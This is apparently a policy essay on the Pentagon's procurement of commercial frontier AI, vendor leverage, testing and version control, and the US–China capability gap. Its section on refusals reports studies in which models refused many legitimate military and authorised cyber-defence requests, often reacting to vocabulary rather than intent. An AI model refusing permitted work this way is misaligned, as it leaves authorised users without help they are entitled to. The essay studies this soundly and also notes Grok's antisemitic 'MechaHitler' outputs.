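These findings plausibly apply to AI. Howell and colleagues argue that open competitions should work best when a technology is changing quickly, has many civilian uses and is better understood by its makers than by the buyer, which describes frontier models well. Open awards also seemed to have a larger advantage in leading to later contracts when the firm was outside the aerospace and defence industry.

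But the typical firm in the main sample had about five employees, so $50,000 and an introduction to the Air Force could make a real difference to it. A frontier developer raises billions of dollars without the Pentagon's help and would hardly change its plans for an award of that size.

The Pentagon also has much less to discover, because it already knows about ChatGPT, whereas it had not known about many of the products that small firms proposed. An open competition could still turn up military uses for a frontier model that officials had not thought of. The benefit might then come mostly from the small companies that connect models to military data, which look more like the firms in the study.

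Bargaining power is probably the biggest difference between dealing with those small firms and dealing with frontier AI companies. The Air Force could fund hundreds of small firms, wait three months and drop the ones it did not like, and it lost little if any one of them left. Only a few companies can build a frontier model, and if the Pentagon lets them decide what to develop, it may have no other supplier for something they leave out. Getting defence-specific features and acceptable terms was a minor problem when the supplier had five employees and badly wanted a large customer, and the study did not measure whether the Air Force got either.

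### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, the Pentagon launched Project Maven to get commercial AI into military use quickly. The first task was to analyse drone video, because the military was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out objects such as vehicles and people. Google became the main industry partner.

Many Google employees learned about the work only after it had begun. In the spring of 2018, thousands signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked the company to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. Google's managers had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They also feared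 the work would damage public trust in Google.

Several employees resigned, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to design AI for weapons but said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

The Pentagon had very little leverage over Google. Lockheed Martin could not risk offending the Pentagon, which accounted for most of its sales, but Maven was worth only millions of dollars to Google, which had more than $100 billion in annual revenue. Google had much more to lose if its engineers left. Google's decision on Maven also had nothing to do with price or performance, the problems that procurement rules mainly address.

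Google's departure did limited damage because Palantir and other firms were willing to do the work. Toh and Mullins write that Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, an image-recognition company, also joined the project.

Pentagon leaders concluded that they needed to do more to win the trust of technology companies and their staff. The department asked an advisory board to draft ethical principles for military AI and adopted a version of them in February 2020. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven, later described the dispute as an early warning and said it was better to have the dispute then than on the verge of a conflict.

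The Pentagon kept relying on private suppliers instead of building the technology itself. Toh and Mullins regret this, arguing that the controversy made people think about the dangers of automating war, but much less about whether the government should outsource such work at all. Bringing it in-house would have been difficult in 2018, when the Pentagon was turning to outside firms for expertise it lacked. The system that grew out of Maven later came to use Anthropic's Claude.

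## 2022 to 2025: frontier models reach the military built for civilian customers

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack knocked out thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Two days later, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for help. Within hours, Musk's rocket company SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, over Ukraine. Ukrainian troops came to rely on this privately run service for everyday communications, directing artillery and flying drones.

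SpaceX, foreign governments and private donors shared the early cost of Starlink service in Ukraine. In September 2022, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying indefinitely and estimated that the next 12 months would cost nearly $400 million. Musk soon said the company would continue anyway. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. That June, the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract for the service.

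What Musk did during particular battles is less certain. Starlink did not work near Russian-occupied Crimea when Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones in 2022, and Musk has said he refused an emergency request to turn it on there. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch coverage off, then accepted that it was already off. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered Starlink shut down over part of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

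Even by SpaceX's own account, the company decided where and how Ukraine's army could use Starlink during the war, and Ukraine had no equivalent service to switch to. A frontier model on a classified network carries less of this risk, because the developer cannot turn off a copy it has delivered. A model that soldiers use through the developer's own cloud is much more like Starlink, because the developer can cut off access.

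### How AI firms came to sell to the military

The leading AI firms had mostly avoided military work, but they loosened their policies in little more than a year. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses, though it still forbade customers from using its models to develop weapons. That June, Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use its models for work such as foreign intelligence analysis. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors. In February 2025, Google withdrew its promise, made after Project Maven, not to design AI for weapons.

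Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks money partly explains these closer ties. Firms that spend heavily on AI infrastructure are looking for government contracts and support while investors grow more sceptical about returns. The firms made all these policy changes themselves, so they could tighten the policies again.

The US government was seeking closer ties with the firms at the same time. In October 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election, President Joe Biden issued the country's first national security memorandum on AI. He told agencies to adopt frontier models for national security work and warned that the country could otherwise lose its technological edge. The memorandum also called for faster permits for AI infrastructure and for protecting the few institutions large enough to develop such models.

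The American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies would largely police their own use of AI. Jack Corrigan, a Georgetown University researcher, objected on economic grounds in DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI*. Corrigan argued that the government, which had traditionally funded research that companies neglected, was now helping a handful of rich companies do more of what they were already doing. If it made enormous models artificially cheap to build, those firms would have less reason to look for efficient methods, while Chinese developers would have a strong incentive to find them because American export controls had left them short of advanced chips.

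Corrigan also doubted that larger models would keep improving enough to justify their cost, but frontier models have since improved very quickly. The warning about China looks more accurate. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model so efficient that Nvidia's share price fell sharply, as Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) recount in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation. The price later recovered when investors decided that cheaper AI might increase demand for chips.

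The Pentagon continued to invest in frontier models under Donald Trump. On 14 July 2025, it announced the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The firms were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI won its award days after an update led its chatbot, Grok, to produce antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". A military customer can receive a model with similar faults if nobody tests the version it is given.

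### The Pentagon's weight as a customer

The Pentagon's four awards, of up to $200 million each, were worth at most $800 million in total. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. If the other three lasted as long, the Pentagon was offering at most $400 million a year. Chatham House puts large US cloud firms' investment in data centres, computing and other infrastructure at over $300 billion in 2025. The awards' annual value would be at most about 0.13 percent of that.

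This comparison sets one customer's spending against what companies invest, so it doesn't measure the Pentagon's share of the AI market. Google is also the only large cloud firm among the four winners. The awards were ceilings, so the Pentagon could spend less, but it also buys AI in other ways. For example, the Army announced plans to buy up to $10 billion of software from Palantir, according to Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*.

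A developer's own revenue is a better comparison. OpenAI took in more than $10 billion in 2025, so an award worth at most $100 million a year would be less than 1 percent of its sales. The Pentagon was a far more important customer to Lockheed Martin, and even to the chip makers of the 1980s, than to OpenAI.

The gap has probably widened since. Gertz and Kilcrease note that in early 2026 the large American cloud companies reported plans to spend $660 billion on AI data centres. Awards of the same size would be only 0.06 percent of that. A firm can also use the government's trust to advertise its models to cautious corporate customers. But the Pentagon cannot expect developers to design their main products around its needs for $100 million a year.

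### Isolated networks and classified data

Most civilians use a frontier model over the internet that runs in a distant data centre. An army cannot count on that in wartime, because an enemy may destroy the data centre or cut the connection. Security rules also keep classified work off public networks, even in peacetime. The military therefore needs models that run on isolated networks, and sometimes on a laptop in the field.

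EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells such systems, tested how much performance a user gives up. In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues trained a small open-weight model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading cloud model, on questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They ran each test at three settings for how much the models reasoned before answering. In these twelve comparisons, the small model did significantly better in three, worse in two and about the same in seven.

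"About the same" means only that the test did not show a clear difference between the two models. On the 142-question cyber test, the small model made an estimated 39 percent more errors at the middle setting, but the margin of uncertainty was larger than that difference. At the highest setting, its error rate was about 35 percent lower than GPT-5's on infantry questions and 69 percent higher on battlefield medicine. EdgeRunner also keeps its tests private. The results still suggest that a small offline model can answer many questions about military doctrine nearly as well as a much larger one. EdgeRunner could build the model only because OpenAI had chosen to publish the original weights.

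Developers train their models mainly on public text, so a new model's training data doesn't include classified documents such as war plans. The military has to supply these itself, either by letting the model search them or by training it further on secure machines.

Public tests can measure a civilian model's military knowledge, but not how well it works in military use. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions written from public American military doctrine and a decade of defence news. GPT-5 answered 92 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A much smaller model improved from 72 to 86 percent after the researchers trained it on similar material.

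GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to decide which questions to keep. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, provided nearly all the funding. But if the result is roughly right, the Pentagon has little need to pay a frontier developer to teach its models public doctrine. The money would be better spent teaching them secret material, which the test did not cover.

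### How often models refuse

Developers train models to refuse requests that could help a criminal or terrorist. A soldier who asks how insurgents build roadside bombs may use the same words as an insurgent, and the model usually cannot check who is asking.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced these limits maliciously or even negligently. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

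For another EdgeRunner paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues had US Army veterans write 221 realistic queries that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers then gave these queries to 31 public models and some of EdgeRunner's own. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another model classified each flagged reply as a refusal, a vague deflection or an admission of ignorance.

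The table includes one model from each of the four firms that won awards in July 2025. "Other" covers deflections, blank replies and cases where the model lacked the information.

| Model | Developer | Answered | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
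| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | EdgeRunner AI | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |

EdgeRunner's own model, which had done so well on military knowledge, refused almost every query, at practically the same rate as the OpenAI model it came from. Learning military facts evidently does not stop a model from refusing. A firm's contract terms are also a poor guide to how often its models refuse. OpenAI accepted broader military use than Anthropic did, yet Claude answered far more of these queries than GPT-5.2.

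These figures greatly overstate how often a model would refuse in ordinary military work, because the veterans chose queries that models were likely to refuse. EdgeRunner also sells military models, so it benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. The researchers tested the public versions, not government versions such as Claude Gov.

*ARMOR 2025*, a test at Virginia Tech (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. But these were exam questions about rules, and the researchers had reviewed them to avoid violent content. One asked what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians, and offered the correct legal test as one of three answers.

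*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) may provide the most realistic figure. It covers 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer networks. Models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, all of them legitimate. They refused 30.5 percent of requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of similar requests without one, which suggests that they often reacted to vocabulary instead of intent. A customer with only authorised users could sensibly ask for a version that does this less.

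The military should not necessarily want a model that never refuses. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, which makes sense for an exam question about the law. In operations, though, someone may ask the model for help with something unlawful, and a refusal could make people stop and check.

### Military tests and stable versions

On the same exam, the models' average accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 percent. Even the best model got about one question in 20 wrong, on subjects such as when soldiers may use force. Picking the right rule from three options is much easier than applying it to confusing reports from a battlefield. None of these tests measures the agentic work that the Pentagon ordered in July 2025, where an early mistake can spoil every later step.

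When the Pentagon tests a new version of Claude, evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations. Such tests need people who understand both the mission and the model. Gledhill warned that a bill Congress was considering in 2025 would cut back the Pentagon's testing requirements just as the department began buying more AI. The bill would also have reduced the cost data that contractors must disclose.

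A test result applies only to the version tested. Civilian customers often welcome automatic upgrades, but an upgrade can cause a system that a commander knows well to start making unfamiliar mistakes. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats a supplier's updates as a military risk for this reason, and also treats the possibility that the supplier withdraws the service as a risk. Guidance for public buyers recommends control over versions, the right to return to an earlier version, and an evaluation of each new version before use.

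However, stability can leave military users with older models. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that a developer's best model usually has a stronger competitor within months. If the Pentagon spent six months testing each release, its users would often get a model that civilians had already replaced. This is a milder version of the delay that left new weapons with outdated chips. New weights are much easier to install than new chips, so faster testing would remove much of the delay.

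### What each kind of contract gives the government

The Pentagon could ask for all of this in a contract, but its rights depend on how it buys. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, compares the main purchasing routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. The table is based on her comparison. The Federal Acquisition Regulation is the government's main set of purchasing rules, and the General Services Administration (GSA) buys common goods and services for many agencies.

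| Route | Where the terms come from | What the government can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (Part 12 of the regulation) | The seller's standard terms, including its usage policy | Broader rights only if the seller agrees, often for more money |
| AI added to an existing software licence | The original licence | Special AI terms only by reopening the whole deal |
| Order through a GSA schedule | The agreement GSA already negotiated | Little that GSA did not obtain |
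| Negotiated contract (Part 15) | Negotiation under the regulation | The widest scope for terms on use, data and transparency, but slowly |
| Other transaction agreement | Negotiation outside the regulation | Whatever both sides accept |

The July 2025 awards were other transaction agreements, which agencies use for research, prototypes and some production. These agreements appeal to technology firms. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies, who generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its usual contracts. They wanted quick awards, room to change the product as they learned more, and terms they could negotiate, including rights to their intellectual property.

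Bowne recommends that the Pentagon use other transactions more often. This seems sensible for AI, because nobody can write a complete specification for a model before trying it. But a flexible contract does not give the Pentagon more bargaining power. If the Pentagon asks a developer to keep an older version available, for example, the developer can refuse or charge for it.

Tillipman considers it normal for sellers to restrict how the government uses their products. Tillipman thinks the more serious failure is that the government buys AI quickly on commercial terms and often fails to get the protections it needs, such as the right to audit a system and safeguards against vendor lock-in. An "any lawful use" clause would not provide either protection.

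Control over the computers that run a model can matter as much as the wording of the contract. Under the Pentagon deal that OpenAI announced in February 2026, the models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety filters. The published terms do not settle whether the Pentagon could make OpenAI remove a filter that blocked a lawful request.

### Where commercial and security interests part

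Gertz and Kilcrease ask more broadly whether the customers who pay for AI will push developers towards products that make the country safer. They consider three security interests: preventing misuse, making models behave as intended, and keeping the American lead. They draw on published research and dozens of confidential interviews, and offer scenarios instead of firm predictions.

Business customers look most helpful to the Pentagon. They worry about regulators and lawsuits, so they should pay more for reliable models, which the Pentagon also wants. People in the industry expect businesses to become the largest market. But only 18 percent of American businesses were using AI for any function, according to Census Bureau surveys that Gertz and Kilcrease cite. Even a careful buyer has trouble comparing the risks of different models from developers' published technical documents.

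Consumers have less reason to demand security. A consumer may worry about a leak of their own data but hardly care whether the same model makes it easier to attack a power grid. Chip makers have a commercial reason to sell to China, and those sales could weaken the American lead. A developer may also keep its best model for its own use, perhaps to trade shares or design drugs. Outsiders would then know less about the model's dangers, and the Pentagon might be unable to buy it.

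Government demand does not always improve security either. Military buyers want predictable systems, but they may press firms to remove safeguards, and governments can use AI for intrusive surveillance.

The government's position also depends on how many firms build frontier models. A monopolist could tightly control access to the most powerful models, but the government would struggle to regulate a company it depended on so heavily. With many firms, the government would have more choice of supplier but less control over who obtained dangerous capabilities. Firms might also be tempted to save money by cutting safeguards if their competitors did without them. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards account for 5 to 16 percent of the computing cost of running leading models. They think a handful of strong rivals is the most likely outcome, and this would probably suit the Pentagon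 best because it could change suppliers.

One proposal is for the government to use its purchases to demand safer and more secure AI. The Pentagon accounts for less than 1 percent of a large developer's revenue, so it cannot achieve much through spending alone. The idea is more promising if banks and hospitals adopt the same standards, much as civilian engineers adopted DARPA's chip-design tools.

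The Pentagon also depends on private investors continuing to fund frontier models. Documents for investors projected that Anthropic would become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. Gertz and Kilcrease describe a possible market in which most customers settle for models with about 80 percent of the best models' performance at 10 percent of their price. Developers would then earn less from their best models and have less reason to build better ones. If the Pentagon still wanted better models, it might have to pay for much more of their development.

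## 2025 and 2026: how large and how lasting the American lead over China is

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first such model, o1, only months earlier and kept its weights secret, whereas DeepSeek published R1's weights for anyone to download. Gul (2026) puts the resulting fall in American technology shares at $1 trillion in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

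In 2022, the United States began requiring licences to ship the best AI chips to China, and many Americans assumed that this and the cost of training would keep Chinese firms well behind. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the release of DeepSeek's R1 as exposing a much narrower gap and weakening the belief that China could imitate but not innovate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

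R1 mattered less than the panic suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that nobody used it for economically valuable work, though people did use the Chinese models of mid-2026 that way. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese developer could reproduce a new method within months, but it did not show that China had caught up.

### Measuring the gap

Most estimates give the American lead in months. Researchers score a Chinese model on a set of tests, then look up when an American model first did as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 145 on it in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored almost 147 in April, so the Chinese model was about seven months behind. That was also the average gap between 2023 and the end of 2025.

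The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compares models using a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score on the same scale, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

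DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. Both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The private test is probably the better guide because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

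The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and points out that an independent index showed a steady gap where CAISI showed a widening one. However, CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and its next major evaluation was more favorable to China. That evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that a Chinese model released in June matched an American one from the previous December.

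Several other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a fair proxy for the gap between the two countries because Chinese firms make most of the best open-weight models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and computer defence.

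| Measured by | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
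| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4.4 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Percentages make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for one of Anthropic's. But when both models score high, it helps to compare the points they missed, and DeepSeek's model missed about 14 percent more than Anthropic's. Models with similar scores on easy tests can also differ widely on hard tasks.

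In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a popular ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. That same month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far below the best American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder gives average scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 76.2 percent for the American models, which took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance, but an intelligence agency might.

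By late November, the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best American model scored 65 on another independent index and the best Chinese model 47, and estimated that China's lag could reach nine months. The index had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models, so some of the increase in the gap came from the new tests.

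### Chips and money

The United States has a much larger lead in resources than in model performance. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's index. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about 1 percent of OpenAI's.

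Z.ai can still raise money. Investors valued it at $7 billion when it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at $65 billion by July. But Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst who made the 3 percent estimate, thinks China's AI industry may make no profit until 2030, because competition among its more than 1,100 language models has led to a price war.

Surprisingly, America's large advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only several months. Either Chinese firms use their chips far more efficiently, or they can easily obtain much of what American firms learn.

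### What would make the lead durable

The American lead has lasted longer than any one American firm's lead. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index between 2023 and 2025 was American. GPT-4 stayed there for about a year, but Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. The United States kept its lead through these changes, which is some of the better evidence for relying on a competitive market.

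If a Chinese developer can reproduce every American advance six months later, the American lead stays at six months. How much that lead matters depends on how fast the technology is improving.

One useful measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes in half its attempts. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, researchers time people on a range of tasks, fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If time horizons double every *d* months, a follower *L* months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

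The testing organisation METR (2026) found that the time horizons of frontier models, meaning the length of tasks they can do, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the leading model's time horizon was about 1.8 times that of a model six months behind. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which raises the ratio to 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the best American model can do 24-hour tasks, a model six months behind can do tasks of about seven and a half hours. The ratio would be about 2.2 for a four-month delay and 4.7 for an eight-month delay.

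These factors are less precise than they look. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. For one leading model, the upper end of METR's range was 2.3 times the central estimate.

The two countries may also improve at different rates. Mozilla calculated in September that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends had continued from a gap of 4.4 months, open-weight models would have caught up in about eleven months. With METR's newer doubling time for the best models, which comes from different tasks, open-weight models would not be catching up at all. These forecasts are a poor basis for defence planning because they depend so much on which doubling time is used.

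For some military purposes, the ratio matters less than when a rival reaches a certain level of capability. Once a Chinese model can find and exploit serious flaws in an American power company's software, the company benefits little from American models being able to do harder things. Six months' warning would help if the company used the time to fix the flaws.

Six months of Pentagon testing would also erase the entire lead, since military users would then get a model roughly as capable as those Chinese civilians could download that day. The Chinese military presumably has delays too, but nobody outside China has measured them the way CAISI measures models.

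### How the lead leaks

Knowledge spreads most simply through publication. Even when a firm withholds the details, rivals learn that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers had reasoning models within months of o1's release.

Epoch doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. American firms also read Chinese papers, including DeepSeek's, which have described useful methods. A follower also has to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy what other firms had learned.

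Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers collected from a stronger one, transfers more. In one example from Epoch, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62 percent on a science test, compared with 72 percent for R1, the model that supplied the answers. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 34 percent. From this and similar cases, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably less than ten.

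Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot, however, attributes Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's design. The White House has sided with Anthropic. Its science office said in July that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for distilling American models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026).

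Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in blaming their rivals' success on copying. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has written extensively about distillation, doubts that it is the major factor. But recent delays suggest that it matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries a Reuters report that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American firms had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot had reportedly started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. The sources are anonymous insiders, but they have less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate how much their companies relied on distillation.

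Stealing a model's weights would transfer far more, but the known cases are less serious. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, for China's benefit, about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. A successful theft of weights might never become public, so the small number of known cases is only weak reassurance.

Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, returned to China from the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, considers them exceptions. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

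Open weights mostly spread knowledge from China to the United States, because the leading American firms keep their best models closed while Chinese firms publish theirs. The American coding tool Cursor, for example, reportedly built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot.

### What protects it

American firms can outbid Chinese ones for researchers. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are paid about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Qian thinks the overall difference is closer to eight to one. Researchers also want chips for their experiments, so the American advantage in computing power helps keep them.

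Chips are probably the strongest protection for the American lead, and that protection comes from the government as well as the market. Chinese developers had been getting around export controls by renting American chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for such rentals above the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that already provided these services have until February 2027 to get a licence.

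Moonshot rents most of its computing power abroad. If it loses all of this access, a person familiar with the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay its next flagship model until about the middle of 2027. A model that is six months behind American models at release would be a year behind them if its successor arrived six months later, and 18 months behind if the successor took a year.

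Other Chinese developers could fill the gap in the meantime. Gul contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms, any of which can disrupt the market. These Chinese firms also differ in how much they depend on foreign chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres. Triolo considers 2027 the critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

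Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expects the two American measures to take effect at different speeds. Blocking distillation mostly affects the later stages of training, so it slows minor updates first. Restricting chips affects the very large initial training runs behind flagship models. If Chan is right, the full effect of the November rule will not be visible until well into 2027.

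### Private developers and the Chinese state

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. The state supplies some of the capital. Besides the one-trillion-yuan national fund, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Z.ai in 2025.

The Chinese armed forces also buy from civilian firms. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined nearly 350 AI equipment contracts that the armed forces and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than traditional state-owned arms makers. The study predates ChatGPT and could use only public records, which leave out the most secret work, but it suggests that China, like the United States, has been trying to get military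 technology from firms with other customers.

Chinese firms may get training data from government work that the Pentagon does not usually offer. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied facial-recognition companies that won contracts with Chinese police and other public security agencies. Some of these agencies had many surveillance cameras and could give a contractor a huge amount of video for training its software, while others had few cameras.

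The economists compared how firms' output changed after the firms won each kind of contract. Firms with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than firms with data-poor ones. Data and trained algorithms from police work were evidently also useful in products for private customers. Every firm in the comparison had won a government contract, so the difference is unlikely to come simply from having the state as a customer.

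This probably does not work for frontier models. Surveillance video is ideal for teaching software to recognise faces, but language models learn mainly from text. Qian argues that Chinese and American developers train on largely the same internet text, most of it Western. Records of soldiers and officials using AI agents might be more valuable. The Pentagon has such records too, but it does not share those on classified networks with the developer.

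### Whether a lead at the frontier decides the contest

American officials and analysts draw very different conclusions from a gap of several months. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, responded to Kimi K3 by warning that the United States could lose the race, and has used the threat to argue for light regulation. His is the simplest form of the market argument, and it is hard to reconcile with November, when the measure that most threatened Chinese developers was a new regulation on the sale of computing power.

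Qian thinks Americans worry too much. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it cannot turn the surplus into AI without more advanced chips. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, any Chinese progress can justify any policy.

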